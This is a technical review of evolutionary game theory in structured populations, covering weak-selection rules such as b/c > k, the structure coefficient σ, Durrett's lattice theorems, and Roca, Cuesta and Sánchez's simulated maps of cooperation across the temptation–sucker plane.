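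One can read the border for rare cooperators from neighbour counts, using a picture from Nowak, Tarnita and Antal (2010), in *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations*. They describe a small group of invaders at weak selection as half of a line, with one end, and the invasion succeeds if the tip advances. With four neighbours, two events can move the tip:

- The cooperator at the tip dies. One cooperator, with a score of 2 + 2S, competes for the site with three defectors who each score T.
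- One of the three defectors around the tip dies. The cooperator at the tip, with a score of 1 + 3S, competes with three defectors who score 0.

The second event is three times as likely as the first, so the cooperators' total advantage, weighted by likelihood, is (2 + 2S − T) + 3(1 + 3S) = 5 + 11S − T. The tip advances when this is positive, as in the table.

### Benefit, cost and the number of neighbours

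The stamp swap and all other games in which a cooperator pays c to give its partner b lie on the line S + T = 1. The correction moves them along this line, and the corner of the new diagram lies on it too. The games with T below the corner's value end in full cooperation and the games above it in full defection, with no mixture in between. Since b/c = T/(T − 1), the corner is the game with b/c = k. Cooperators therefore win under death–birth updating if

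b/c > k.

Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues had published this rule earlier in 2006, in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*. The stamp swap with b = 3 and c = 1 lies exactly on the corner for three neighbours, where neither strategy has an advantage at any x.

The neighbourhood probabilities explain why the boundary depends on the number of neighbours. When a cooperator and a defector both border the site left empty by a player's death, the cooperator has on average exactly one more cooperating neighbour than the defector, whatever the value of x. This extra neighbour adds b to the cooperator's score, while cooperating lowers its score by c for each of its k neighbours. The cooperator therefore has the higher score if b > kc.

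Under pairwise comparison, the rival cooperator and defector are neighbours, and on average they have the same number of cooperating neighbours. The cooperator pays kc but gets no extra benefit, so it loses at every b/c. Under imitation updating, the revising player also counts its own score, so the condition, b/c > k + 2, is stricter than under death–birth updating.

### The snowdrift region again

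Under pairwise comparison, the borders become T = 1 + (k − 1)S and T = 1 + S/(k − 1), and they still meet at T = 1, S = 0. Both run through the snowdrift region, where cooperators and defectors coexist in the wedge between them. Cooperators die out on the low-S side of the wedge, and defectors die out on the high-S side. Within the wedge, cooperators are more frequent than in a well-mixed population if T < 1 + S and less frequent if T > 1 + S.

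For the shared snowdrift, with T = 1 + r, S = 1 − r and k neighbours per player, everyone cooperates if r is below 1/k and nobody does if r is above 1 − 1/k. The network raises cooperation above the well-mixed level if r is below 1/2. With eight neighbours the limits are 0.125 and 0.875, fairly close to the 0.1 and 0.78 in the simulations by Fu and colleagues. The formula agrees less well with the simulations at intermediate r. At r = 0.3 it gives 77 per cent cooperators, more than the well-mixed 70 per cent, while the simulations had fewer than 70 per cent. Ohtsuki and Nowak claimed only qualitative agreement with Hauert and Doebeli, who had not simulated weak selection.

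Under death–birth and imitation updating, Δ is positive for every shared snowdrift game, so the network favours cooperators. With death–birth updating, defectors disappear when r is below (k + 1)/(k(k − 1)), which is 0.42 for four neighbours and 0.16 for eight. Changing who competes with whom reverses the effect of the network at high r, even though all the rules involve copying and selection is equally weak.

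### The structure coefficient

Tarnita, Ohtsuki and colleagues (2009), in *Strategy selection in structured populations*, studied finite populations in which offspring sometimes mutate to a random strategy. Neither strategy can then disappear for good, and each has an average share over the long run. They called a strategy favoured if this share is above one half. For weak selection they proved that cooperation is favoured if

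T − S < σ,

where the structure coefficient σ depends on the network, the update rule, the population size and the mutation rate, but not on the payoffs.

The proof uses the fact that payoffs enter the model only when multiplied by the strength of selection, so if selection is weak, only terms linear in the payoffs matter. Renaming the strategies must also leave the dynamics unchanged, so R and P must have equal weight, as must S and T. The proof covers update rules under which all players are equally likely to die or all are equally likely to reproduce.

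For death–birth updating on a large network with k neighbours and rare mutation, σ = (k + 1)/(k − 1), or 5/3 for four neighbours and 9/7 for eight. The line T − S = σ passes through the corner of Ohtsuki and Nowak's diagram. Other structures have other values:

- In a large well-mixed population σ = 1, and no prisoner's dilemma satisfies the condition, because T − S is always above 1.
- On a ring of N players, each with two neighbours, σ = 3 − 8/N. Axelrod's game has T − S = 2.5, so a ring favours cooperation in it if it has more than 16 players.
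- On a star, where one central player is linked to all the others, σ = 1 for any number of players from three upwards. The average player has fewer than two neighbours, but the rule for regular networks fails because the hub has so many more than the rest.

Because σ does not depend on the payoffs, one can find it from games defined only by a benefit b and a cost c. If cooperation in those games requires b/c to exceed a critical value B, then σ = (B + 1)/(B − 1). Tarnita and colleagues used this to get σ = ((k + 1)N − 4k)/((k − 1)N) for a regular network of N players with k neighbours each. With eight neighbours, σ is 1.24 for 100 players and 1.29 for a very large population. Frequent mutation also changes σ. With six players, three neighbours each and a mutation rate of 0.1, simulations gave 0.937, while the formula for rare mutation gives 1.

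A strategy can persist without being favoured in this sense. At T = 2 and S = 0 with four neighbours, T − S is above 5/3, so cooperation is not favoured. Yet Δ is 0.3, rare cooperators spread, and in a very large population they settle at 30 per cent. At T = 1.1 and S = −0.5, T − S is 1.6, so cooperation is favoured, but rare cooperators die out. They take over only if they start with more than 40 per cent of the population. In the region of mixture, cooperators make up more than half the population when T − S is below σ and less than half when it is above. Where the outcome depends on the start, cooperators need less than half the population to take over when T − S is below σ and more than half when it is above.

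Many papers use a third criterion, the chance that a single cooperator among N − 1 defectors eventually takes over. Without selection this chance is 1/N, and selection favours cooperation in this sense if it raises the chance. *Hyperedge approximation for stochastic processes on higher-order networks* (2026) extends the resulting condition to games played in groups. For pairs under death–birth updating the condition is

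(k + 1)² + (2k² − 2k − 1)S > (k² − k + 1)T,

which for four neighbours is 25 + 23S > 13T. This is another straight line through the same corner. It marks the games in which the cooperators' advantage is zero when they are one third of the population, whereas on the line T − S = σ it is zero at one half. All these criteria agree for games with a plain benefit and cost, where the advantage is the same at every x, and they can differ everywhere else.

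### What Durrett proved

Pair approximation is not rigorous, and it ignores loops in the network, which are common in lattices. In *Spatial evolutionary games with small selection coefficients* (2014), Rick Durrett replaced it with theorems for infinite lattices in three or more dimensions. The theorems cover games whose payoffs differ only slightly from 1, with any symmetric neighbourhood of limited range.

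His method traces strategies backwards in time. Without selection, each player occasionally copies a random neighbour, so a player's strategy can be traced back through a line of earlier players. These lines follow random walks on the lattice and merge when they meet. Two players whose lines have merged must have the same strategy. In three or more dimensions, two lines may never meet, so both strategies can persist side by side. In one or two dimensions, they always meet eventually, and the method fails. The theorems therefore don't cover the square lattice, on which nearly all the simulated diagrams are based.

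Under weak selection, the density of cooperators on large spatial scales follows a differential equation with one term for the spatial spread of strategies and another given by the replicator equation of a modified game. Durrett's death–birth diagram has the same corner as Ohtsuki and Nowak's, at S = −1/(k − 1) and T = 1 + 1/(k − 1), and he proved that the structure coefficient σ is (k + 1)/(k − 1). If all players in a neighbourhood have equal weight, k is the number of players in it, whether or not they are neighbours of each other.

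The tilt of the borders depends on loops in the network. For the cubic lattice with six neighbours, the corner is at T = 1.2 and S = −0.2. Durrett lists the probabilities, some of them from simulation, that nearby lines of descent never meet. These imply that rare cooperators spread on the line S = 0 up to about T = 2.1, whereas Ohtsuki and Nowak's formula for k = 6 gives a limit of T = 7. The region of mixture is much narrower on the lattice because nearby lines are more likely to meet there than on a random network.

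Durrett's theorems also show that the outcome does not depend on the initial state. Where the changed game is a stag hunt, one strategy takes over the infinite lattice, and cooperators win if T − S < σ. On the cubic lattice σ is 7/5, so cooperators win in 82 per cent of the stag hunt square with T between 0 and 1 and S between −1 and 0. In a well-mixed population that starts with half cooperators, they win in 50 per cent of the square. In the region of mixture, Durrett proved that both strategies persist and that the cooperator frequency is close to the value for the changed game.

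Durrett reports that both death–birth and birth–death updating lower the frequency of cooperators in the snowdrift game with T = 1.62 and S = 0.38. This seems to contradict the claim that death–birth updating always helps cooperators in this game, but the formula he applies has S − P where his derivation has S − T. With S − T, death–birth updating raises the frequency of cooperators on the cubic lattice, in agreement with Ohtsuki and Nowak.

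### Exact lines for any network

For finite populations, the same idea of merging lines of descent now gives exact conditions. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations*, proved one for death–birth updating on any network, with weak selection and scores averaged over neighbours. A single cooperator is more likely to take over than it would be by chance if

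(S − 1)η₁ + Sη₂ + Tη₃ > (S + T − 1)Λ.

Here η₁, η₂ and η₃ are the average times two random walkers take to meet if they start one, two or three steps apart, and Λ is the corresponding time for three walkers. The network determines all four numbers, so every network has its own straight boundary in the T–S plane. On the line S + T = 1, the right-hand side is zero and the condition reduces to b/c > η₂/(η₃ − η₁), if η₃ > η₁.

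In a complete network of N players, where everyone is linked to everyone, the boundary crosses the line T + S = 1 at T = 1 − 1/N and S = 1/N. Selection can work against cooperation even in a few harmony games near the corner at T = 1 and S = 0, because a cooperator in a small population helps every rival but never itself. On a star, the boundary crosses the line at that corner, so selection never favours cooperation in a simple benefit-and-cost game, however large the benefit.

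According to *The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity* (Wang, Li and Szolnoki, 2026), computing these exact results for a population of about a thousand already takes more memory than a personal laptop has, and the largest published case has around 5,000 players. The same laptop can simulate a lattice of 160,000 players.

### What the limit leaves out

Wang, Li and Szolnoki also show how much the outcome depends on the strength of selection. They ran death–birth updating on a 100 × 100 lattice at T = 1.7 and S = 0, with a fitness of exp(β × score). For four neighbours, Ohtsuki and Nowak's formula predicts a lasting mixture with 47 per cent cooperators. A lasting mixture appeared at β = 0.1, but at β = 0.01 the pattern looked like random copying, and one strategy soon took over by chance. The formula assumes an infinite population, in which even the weakest selection eventually outweighs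 chance. In a finite population, selection must be weak enough for the formula to apply but strong enough to prevent one strategy from taking over by chance. If selection is weaker than that, only each strategy's probability of taking over matters, and the region of mixture has no practical meaning.

Like any strong noise, weak selection also dissolves the frozen islands and straight fronts that shaped the earlier diagrams.

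Under pairwise comparison, the weak-selection limit does not predict that cooperators survive in the prisoner's dilemma. Ohtsuki and Nowak's corner at T = 1 agrees with what Szabó, Vukov and Szolnoki found on the square lattice at very high noise, but not with the cooperation they found above T = 1 at moderate noise. Durrett's theorems don't resolve this discrepancy, because they hold only when selection is weak enough for the game in question, and they don't specify how weak. For stronger selection one has to simulate, as Roca and colleagues did with the Fermi rule at several selection strengths.

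## The diagrams recomputed by Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez, 2006–2009

On a lattice all players have the same number of neighbours, but in most real contact networks a few members have very many contacts and the rest have few. Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts (2006), in *Evolutionary dynamics of social dilemmas in structured heterogeneous populations*, mapped the outcome on such uneven networks for T between 0 and 2 and S between −1 and 1, an area that contains one unit square from each of the four regions.

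Their 10,000 players had four neighbours on average and used the replicator rule, and half of them cooperated at the start. The number of neighbours varied only moderately in the least uneven networks. The most uneven networks came from the Barabási–Albert model, which adds players one at a time and tends to link each newcomer to players who already have many links. A few hubs end up with far more neighbours than the other players, and the oldest hubs are also neighbours of each other. Santos and colleagues also shuffled the links of these networks at random, which kept each player's number of neighbours the same but removed the special ties between hubs.

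Cooperators did better than in a well-mixed population in all three dilemmas, and the more uneven the network, the better they did.

- In the snowdrift game, cooperators dominated at every T on the shuffled networks. On the unshuffled ones, defectors died out over the whole region.
- In the stag hunt, a well-mixed population that starts half cooperative reaches full cooperation only above the line S = T − 1. On the shuffled networks cooperators survived below this line alongside defectors, and on the unshuffled ones they eliminated defectors there.
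- In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperators survived in a band below S = 0, which was widest on the unshuffled networks. The lower edge of the band had only a gentle slope, so a more negative S hurt cooperators more than a larger T did.

Hubs explain much of this. In a prisoner's dilemma with T = 1.5 and S = −0.5, a cooperating hub with 40 neighbours, half of them defectors, scores 20 − 10 = 10. A defector with four neighbours scores at most 6, so defectors around the hub copy it, which raises the hub's score further. A defecting hub in the same position scores 30, but its score falls each time a neighbour copies it.

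The hub has this advantage only because players add up their payoffs. If they average them, the cooperating hub gets 0.25 and the defector with four cooperating neighbours gets 1.5. Maciejewski, Fu and Hauert (2013) report in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Populations with Heterogeneous Structures* that averaging can remove the benefit of uneven networks altogether. Where everyone has the same number of neighbours, averaging changes only the strength of selection.

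When payoffs are added up, setting P to 0 can also affect the outcome, because it changes a hub's score more than other players' scores. A map of the T–S plane for an uneven network therefore describes games with P = 0, and other games may behave differently after rescaling. Luthi, Tomassini and Pestelacci (2009), in *Evolutionary Games on Networks and Payoff Invariance Under Replicator Dynamics*, proposed a scoring method that avoids this problem. In their simulations, it produced less cooperation than adding up payoffs, but still a considerable amount. *Scale-free networks may not necessarily witness cooperation* (2021) reports that the number of neighbours each player has does not determine the outcome by itself, which agrees with the effect of shuffling.

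### Two objections to the 2002 maps

Hauert's maps were still the only ones covering the whole temptation–sucker plane for lattices when Carlos Roca, José Cuesta and Ángel Sánchez, of the Universidad Carlos III in Madrid, set out to replace them. They considered the earlier maps inconclusive, and published their study in *Physical Review E* in 2009.

Hauert stopped his runs after 48 generations, but Roca and colleagues found that lattices of that size need well over 1,000 to settle when copying is partly random. Their stag hunt with T = 0.65 and S = −0.65 shows why. With eight neighbours each, a defector on a straight border scores 1.95 and the cooperators opposite score 3.05. Under best-takes-over, the defector switches to cooperation in the next generation. Under the replicator rule, it picks one of its eight neighbours at random and, if that neighbour is one of the three cooperators, copies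 it with probability 1.1/13.2, so its chance of switching is only about 3 per cent per generation.

Hauert had kept the runs short so that no strategy could spread across the whole lattice and let its finite size affect the results. Roca and colleagues replied that near the boundary between full cooperation and full defection, clusters have to grow until they fill the population, so the lattice cannot reach its final state without its finite size having an effect. They argued that lattice size matters mainly at the start, because a larger lattice is more likely to contain a group from which cooperation can spread. Simulating a larger lattice tests for this, whereas stopping early adds an error of unknown size.

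The other objection was that Hauert had subtracted the well-mixed outcome from the lattice outcome and attributed the difference to space, although a lattice differs from a well-mixed population in two ways. Players on a lattice keep the same few partners, and those partners are often partners of each other. A random network in which everyone has the same number of neighbours as on the lattice has only the first feature, so Roca and colleagues ran every game on such networks too.

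### The new simulations

Each population had 10,000 players, half of whom cooperated at the start unless stated otherwise. Players had four or eight neighbours on a square lattice, or six on a triangular one. Roca and colleagues varied T and S in steps of 0.05, which gave 1,681 games, and ran each game 100 times for 10,000 generations. If neither strategy had taken over the population by then, they averaged the cooperator frequency over the last tenth of the run. Their grid has 78 prisoner's dilemmas below the Moore growth line, compared with three in Hauert's.

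Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez compared five copying rules: best-takes-over, the replicator rule, the Fermi rule, the multiple replicator rule and the Moran rule. Under the multiple replicator rule, a player compares itself with all its neighbours at once, as in one version of Hauert and Doebeli's model. The Moran rule is close to Hauert's proportional updating, but adjusts scores so that none are negative.

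To summarise each map, they averaged the cooperator frequency over the unit square for each game. In a well-mixed population that starts half cooperative, this average is 1 for harmony, 0.5 for the stag hunt, 0.5 for the snowdrift game and 0 for the prisoner's dilemma. (The caption of the well-mixed maps gives the three starting fractions as 1/3, 1/5 and 2/3. The 1/5 must be a misprint for 1/2, because starting from a fifth would give 0.125 in the stag hunt, not the 0.5 printed beside the map.)

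The next table gives the averages for a lattice with eight neighbours and synchronous updating. It leaves out the Harmony game because cooperators won almost everywhere in it under every rule.

| Copying rule | Stag hunt | Snowdrift | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-mixed population | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Best-takes-over | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.20 |
| Multiple replicator | 0.88 | 0.42 | 0.04 |
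| Replicator | 0.83 | 0.41 | 0.04 |
| Fermi, K = 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Moran | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.0005 |

The stag hunt is the only dilemma in which the lattice helps cooperators under all five rules. Roca and colleagues thought this might matter beyond the models, because earlier work had suggested that games whose payoffs evolve tend to become stag hunts.

In the snowdrift game, the lattice lowers cooperation by about a fifth under the two replicator rules and the Fermi rule, leaves average cooperation unchanged under the Moran rule, and raises it under the best-takes-over rule.

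In the prisoner's dilemma, only the best-takes-over rule makes a substantial difference. The average of 0.04 under the replicator rule is equivalent to full cooperation in 4 per cent of the square and none elsewhere. The grid may miss some of the effect, since Hauert and Szabó's threshold for the noisy stamp swap on a four-neighbour lattice is closer to the corner than the nearest grid point in the region, but such a small area would barely change the average.

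### The lines T − S = 5/3 and T − S = 2

Under best-takes-over, the most important boundary is the one where straight fronts stop advancing. With eight neighbours, this is Hauert's growth line, T − S = 5/3. On the triangular lattice, a player on a straight edge has four neighbours on its own side and two on the other. A cooperator there scores 4 + 2S and the defector opposite scores 2T, so cooperators advance if 2T < 4 + 2S, or

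T − S < 2.

This line runs diagonally across the prisoner's dilemma square from T = 1, S = −1 to T = 2, S = 0, and the whole stag hunt square lies on its cooperative side. The simulated averages fit these lines fairly well. With eight neighbours, 94 per cent of the stag hunt square and 22 per cent of the prisoner's dilemma square lie on the cooperative side, and the averages are 0.95 and 0.20. With six neighbours, the averages are 0.98 and 0.36. The prisoner's dilemma average is well below the one half of the square on the cooperative side, presumably because defectors persist in much of the area where cooperators can advance.

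Cooperation doesn't change smoothly across these maps. On the line S = 0, the cooperator frequency at exactly T = 1.4 differed sharply from its values at 1.3999 and 1.4001. At T = 7/5, a defector with five cooperating neighbours scores the same as a cooperator with seven, so neither copies the other. Many points of the new grid lie on such ties, so a single point can be unrepresentative of the games around it, as in Hauert's grid.

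### Clustering

The random networks separate the effect of having few partners from the effect of geometry. The table gives the averages for both kinds of network.

| Rule | Neighbours | Stag hunt: lattice | Stag hunt: random | Snowdrift: lattice | Snowdrift: random | Prisoner's dilemma: lattice | Prisoner's dilemma: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replicator | 4 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.005 | 0.012 |
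| Replicator | 6 | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.034 | 0.014 |
| Replicator | 8 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.038 | 0.012 |
| Best-takes-over | 4 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Best-takes-over | 6 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| Best-takes-over | 8 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.07 |

With four neighbours, the lattice and the random network give similar results. With six or eight, the lattice promotes cooperation much more than the random network in the stag hunt under the replicator rule, and in the snowdrift game and the prisoner's dilemma under best-takes-over. Roca and colleagues attribute this difference to the clustering coefficient, the probability that two neighbours of a player are also neighbours of each other. It is 0 on the four-neighbour lattice, 2/5 on the triangular lattice, 3/7 on the eight-neighbour lattice, and close to 0 in a large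 random network.

Triangles help cooperation because a player who starts to cooperate needs other cooperators nearby. On the eight-neighbour lattice, a defector on a straight border who copies a cooperator has three cooperating neighbours. In a random network, such a defector is guaranteed only one, the player they copied.

The comparison also shows that some of the effects Hauert attributed to space do not come from the lattice's geometry. Under the replicator rule with eight neighbours, the snowdrift average falls from 0.50 to 0.44 on the random network and to 0.41 on the lattice, so having few partners accounts for more than half of the drop. In the stag hunt under best-takes-over, the average rises from 0.50 to 0.91 even on the random network. In the prisoner's dilemma with four neighbours and the replicator rule, cooperators do slightly better on the random network than on the lattice,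 as Hauert and Szabó had found under the Fermi rule.

Clustering also explained an older disagreement. Cohen and co-workers had concluded that random networks support cooperation as well as lattices do, and that the important factor is keeping the same partners. Ifti and co-workers, and Tomassini and co-workers, had found that clustering matters. Cohen's group had used lattices with four neighbours per site, which contain no triangles and so have no clustering, while the other two groups had used lattices with eight.

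But the clustering coefficient is not a complete explanation, as Szabó, Vukov and Szolnoki had shown with a lattice of four-player cliques. In their review, Roca and colleagues accepted that the triangles must overlap across the whole network for cooperation to spread, and they limited their claim to networks that look the same from every site.

### Shortcuts and the timing of updates

In a small-world network most neighbours are local, but a few long-range links make the network easy to cross. Roca and colleagues built such networks by reshuffling the links of the eight-neighbour lattice with a probability of 1 per cent, without changing anyone's number of neighbours. This barely changed the averages. The stag hunt average went from 0.832 to 0.825 under the replicator rule, and the prisoner's dilemma average went from 0.204 to 0.197 under best-takes-over. The populations settled faster,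 because clusters of cooperators could spread through the shortcuts. Reshuffling so few links leaves nearly all the triangles intact, so the small change in the averages supports the view that clustering rather than distance determines the final state.

The timing of updates, which Huberman and Glance had blamed for Nowak and May's results, made almost no difference under the replicator rule. Average cooperation in the stag hunt was 0.832 with synchronous updating and 0.835 with asynchronous updating. Under best-takes-over, average cooperation in the snowdrift game fell from 0.61 to 0.51 with asynchronous updating, mainly in games with S below about 0.3 and T above 5/3. In many of these games, a straight front of cooperators advances only if all the defectors facing it switch at the same time.

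Roca and colleagues place Huberman and Glance's game in this area and call the influence of timing the exception. That game had S = 0, though, and its players also played against themselves, unlike those in the new simulations. Without self-play, straight fronts stop advancing at T = 5/3 when S = 0, even with synchronous updating.

The Moran rule is also a larger exception than their description suggests. Under this rule, asynchronous updating raised average cooperation from 0.60 to 0.74 in the stag hunt, from 0.50 to 0.65 in the snowdrift game and from 0.0005 to 0.03 in the prisoner's dilemma. Nowak, Bonhoeffer and May had seen a change in the same direction on the line S = 0 in 1994, in a model where scores affected only the odds of winning a site.

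### Strong and weak selection

The Fermi rule let Roca and colleagues vary the strength of selection. On the eight-neighbour lattice they used K = 0.1, 1 and 10.

| K | Stag hunt | Snowdrift | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.0001 |
| 10 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0 |

At K = 0.1 the map resembles the one for the replicator rule. As selection weakens, the lattice matters less, and its effect becomes more symmetrical about the line S + T = 1. Games that mirror each other across this line, such as the snowdrift game at T = 1.5, S = 0.25 and the stag hunt at T = 0.75, S = −0.5, shift in the same direction. Ohtsuki and Nowak's correction Δ for pairwise comparison has the same value at both points, so the simulations agree with the theory in this respect. (In quoting the theory, Roca and colleagues exchanged the formulas for death–birth and imitation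 updating, and so named imitation as the more favourable rule for cooperators.)

The averages are only roughly symmetric. At K = 10 the stag hunt average is back to just below its well-mixed value, but the snowdrift average is still 0.08 below its own. The claim that lattices always help in the stag hunt therefore does not hold when selection is this weak.

Roca and colleagues attribute the change to players copying each other almost at random under weak selection. A successful group's strategy then spreads into the rest of the population before it can affect the neighbourhood where it succeeded, so large clusters don't form.

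### Local and global frequencies

In a well-mixed population, everyone's payoff depends on the overall cooperator frequency x. On a network, it depends on the frequency x̂ among the player's own neighbours. With k neighbours, a cooperator scores k[x̂ + (1 − x̂)S] and a defector scores kx̂T. Roca and colleagues explain the opposite effects on the stag hunt and snowdrift games with the single assumption that clustering makes x̂ larger than x where strategies compete.

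Suppose the frequency of cooperation is 0.1 higher in local neighbourhoods than in the whole population. In the stag hunt with T = 0.75 and S = −0.25, cooperation spreads only above a frequency of x* = 0.5. If 45 per cent of a well-mixed population cooperate, a cooperator earns 0.3125 per game and a defector 0.3375, so cooperation dies out. On a lattice with the same overall frequency, players compete in neighbourhoods where 55 per cent cooperate. A cooperator there earns 0.4375 and a defector 0.4125, so cooperation spreads, which raises the local frequency further.

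The drivers' snowdrift game, with T = 1.5 and S = 0.5, also has x* = 0.5, but the two strategies earn the same at that frequency and the population stays there. On the lattice, change stops when the local frequency reaches 0.5, when the frequency in the whole population is only 0.4.

The harmony game and the prisoner's dilemma have no x* between 0 and 1, so by this reasoning a higher x̂ changes nothing. This fits the small effects under the replicator rule.

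In the simulated stag hunt at T = 0.65 and S = −0.65, x* is 0.65, so a well-mixed population that starts half cooperative would end in defection. On the lattice, cooperators with few cooperating neighbours disappeared in the first generations, while those with many converted the defectors around them. Because of the lattice's triangles, each convert also had several cooperating neighbours, and the clusters grew until they filled the lattice. In the snowdrift game, a forming cluster raises the payoff of the defectors around it more than that of its own members, and it breaks up. Because the process stops this early, the lattice reduces cooperation in the snowdrift game by less than it increases it in the stag hunt.

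The account is less convincing for best-takes-over, because it gives rival cooperators and defectors the same x̂. When each player has eight neighbours, a cooperator on a straight border has five cooperating neighbours and the defector opposite has three. That difference produces the line T − S = 5/3 and lets cooperators advance in part of the prisoner's dilemma region. Roca and colleagues say that the network has basically the same effect under every rule, and that best-takes-over differs because it is deterministic, so whole fronts advance evenly.

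### Why Nowak and May disagreed with Hauert and Doebeli

The lattice helped cooperators in Nowak and May's study but usually harmed them in Hauert and Doebeli's. The two studies used different games and different copying rules. Hauert and Doebeli attributed their result to the snowdrift game, whose payoffs make clusters branch. Roca and colleagues objected that Nowak and May's games lie on the border of the snowdrift region, where neither the payoffs nor the well-mixed outcome changes abruptly, so there would be no cause for a sudden change in how clusters behave.

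To separate the effect of the game from that of the rule, Roca and colleagues ran the games along each study's line (S = 0 and S + T = 2) under both rules, with eight neighbours.

| Copying rule | Lattice helps cooperators on both lines up to |
|---|---|
| Best-takes-over | T ≈ 1.7 |
| Replicator | T ≈ 1.15 |

The crossover depends on the update rule and hardly at all on the game. Killingback and Doebeli's 1996 finding of fewer hawks under best-takes-over fits this pattern. Above the crossover, the lattice lowers cooperation on the line S + T = 2. On the line S = 0, it only stops raising cooperation, because a well-mixed population there has no cooperators.

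This settles why the two studies reached opposite conclusions, but it doesn't show that Roca and colleagues were right to claim that clusters behave alike in both games. Their argument about the border between the games rules out a sudden change but allows a gradual one, and the line S + T = 2 meets that border only at T = 2. Fu, Nowak and Hauert later used the replicator rule for both games and still found compact clusters in the prisoner's dilemma and branching ones in the snowdrift game.

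### What survives of Hauert's maps

Roca and colleagues confirmed that the growth line for eight neighbours works well under best-takes-over, where the fate of a 3 × 3 cluster predicts the fate of the population almost regardless of how many players cooperate at the start. The prediction fails under the replicator rule because the boundary in the stag hunt moves with the starting fraction of cooperators.

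| Cooperators at the start | Well-mixed | Lattice, replicator | Lattice, best-takes-over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| 2/3 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.97 |

These stag hunt averages also bear on Hauert's report that, under rules that involve chance, space evens out differences in the starting mixture, which would harm cooperators after a start with many of them. Roca and colleagues rejected this claim because they found that the lattice helped cooperators from all three starting points. Space did even out the differences under the replicator rule, where the averages range only from 0.75 to 0.87, compared with 0.25 to 0.75 in a well-mixed population. The harm to cooperators did not appear, but Hauert had reported it for a start with 80 per cent cooperators, which the new study didn't test. A well-mixed population that starts there has an average of 0.875,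 so the lattice would harm cooperators if its average were even slightly lower.

Hauert's finding that synchronous and asynchronous updating give similar maps also holds, apart from the exceptions under best-takes-over and the Moran rule. Roca and colleagues criticised him for saying that his conclusions were almost independent of the update rule. They probably misread him, because he wrote "the update rule of the lattice", meaning the timing of updates. In the next sentence he added that more chance in the players' own rules brings the outcome closer to the well-mixed one, which the new simulations confirmed.

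The two studies report similar results for the prisoner's dilemma but judge them differently. Hauert called the area where spatial structure helps cooperators small but important. Roca and colleagues considered the effect negligible under every update rule except best-takes-over.

His results for the snowdrift game hold only for particular update rules. He had concluded that space generally favours hawks, which is true under the replicator and Fermi rules, but that with eight neighbours it favours doves for T between 1 and 2. In the new averages for the snowdrift square, doves gain under best-takes-over with synchronous updating and under the Moran rule with asynchronous updating.

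## Players who do not copy the best neighbour, 2005–2026

The copying rules used in the diagrams so far roughly resemble the way genes spread, but people can also work out which strategy would give them the highest payoff, learn from their own past payoffs, or follow a habit. Sysi-Aho and colleagues found that a lattice has the opposite effect at both ends of the line S + T = 2 when players choose best replies instead of copying, and later work extended the comparison to the whole plane.

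### Best replies and the chequerboard

When everyone plays their four von Neumann neighbours, a chequerboard of cooperators and defectors is stable under best replies exactly where T > 1 and S > 0. Each cooperator has four defecting neighbours and scores 4S. It would score 0 by defecting, so it keeps cooperating if S > 0. Each defector has four cooperating neighbours and scores 4T. It would score 4 by cooperating, so it keeps defecting if T > 1.

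The average player on the chequerboard scores 2(S + T), which is more than the 4 each player scores when everyone cooperates if S + T > 2. For the drivers, with T = 1.5 and S = 0.5, the outcome is unfair, since shovellers score 2 and sitters 6. But the average is 4, the same as if everyone shovelled, whereas each driver in a well-mixed population scores only 3 over four games.

Imitators cannot keep such a pattern. Every player a shoveller can see is a sitter scoring three times as much, so shovellers tend to become sitters under any rule that favours higher scores.

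Szabó, Szolnoki and colleagues (2010), in *Ordering in spatial evolutionary games for pairwise collective strategy updates*, mapped the plane at K = 0.25 for imitators and for players who choose best replies. Imitators followed the Fermi rule. Best-reply players used the same formula with the difference between their present score and the score they would get by switching, so they sometimes made a switch that lowered their score. Chequerboard order appeared only for best replies, and only where T > 1 and S > 0.

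A random start produces many small chequerboard patches, some with cooperators on the black squares and others with cooperators on the white ones. These patches keep growing only if players occasionally make harmful changes. When Szabó and colleagues forbade such changes, the patches soon froze, as in Sysi-Aho and colleagues' irregular patterns. When harmful changes were allowed, the boundaries between patches moved and the larger patches absorbed the smaller ones. The shortfall in average payoff was then inversely proportional to the square root of time, so it halved each time the elapsed time quadrupled.

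This affects the cooperator frequency as well as the pattern. At T = 1.1 and S = 0.5, a well-mixed population has 83 per cent cooperators. On a lattice without noise, a player defects only if all four neighbours cooperate, and frozen patterns can have 50 to 80 per cent cooperators. With a little noise and enough time, the lattice reaches the chequerboard and exactly half cooperate. The average score is then 3.2, compared with 3.7 in the well-mixed population.

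### A magnet in the payoff plane

The chequerboard pattern also occurs in antiferromagnets, materials in which neighbouring atoms point in opposite directions. For players who earn 1 when they choose differently from a neighbour and 0 otherwise, Szabó and colleagues recovered Lars Onsager's exact result for magnets, that the chequerboard order disappears when K exceeds 1/ln(1 + √2), or about 1.13.

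This threshold, once rescaled, also applies to part of the snowdrift region. A player's best reply depends on the gain S from cooperating with a defecting neighbour and the loss T − 1 from cooperating with a cooperating one. On the line S = T − 1 the two are equal, and the game is Onsager's case with payoffs multiplied by S. The critical noise is then 1.13 × S, or 0.57 for the drivers. At K = 0.25, order on this line requires S above 0.22. *Congestion phenomena caused by matching pennies in evolutionary games* (2015) treats games off the line as magnets in an external field, and the field lowers the critical noise.

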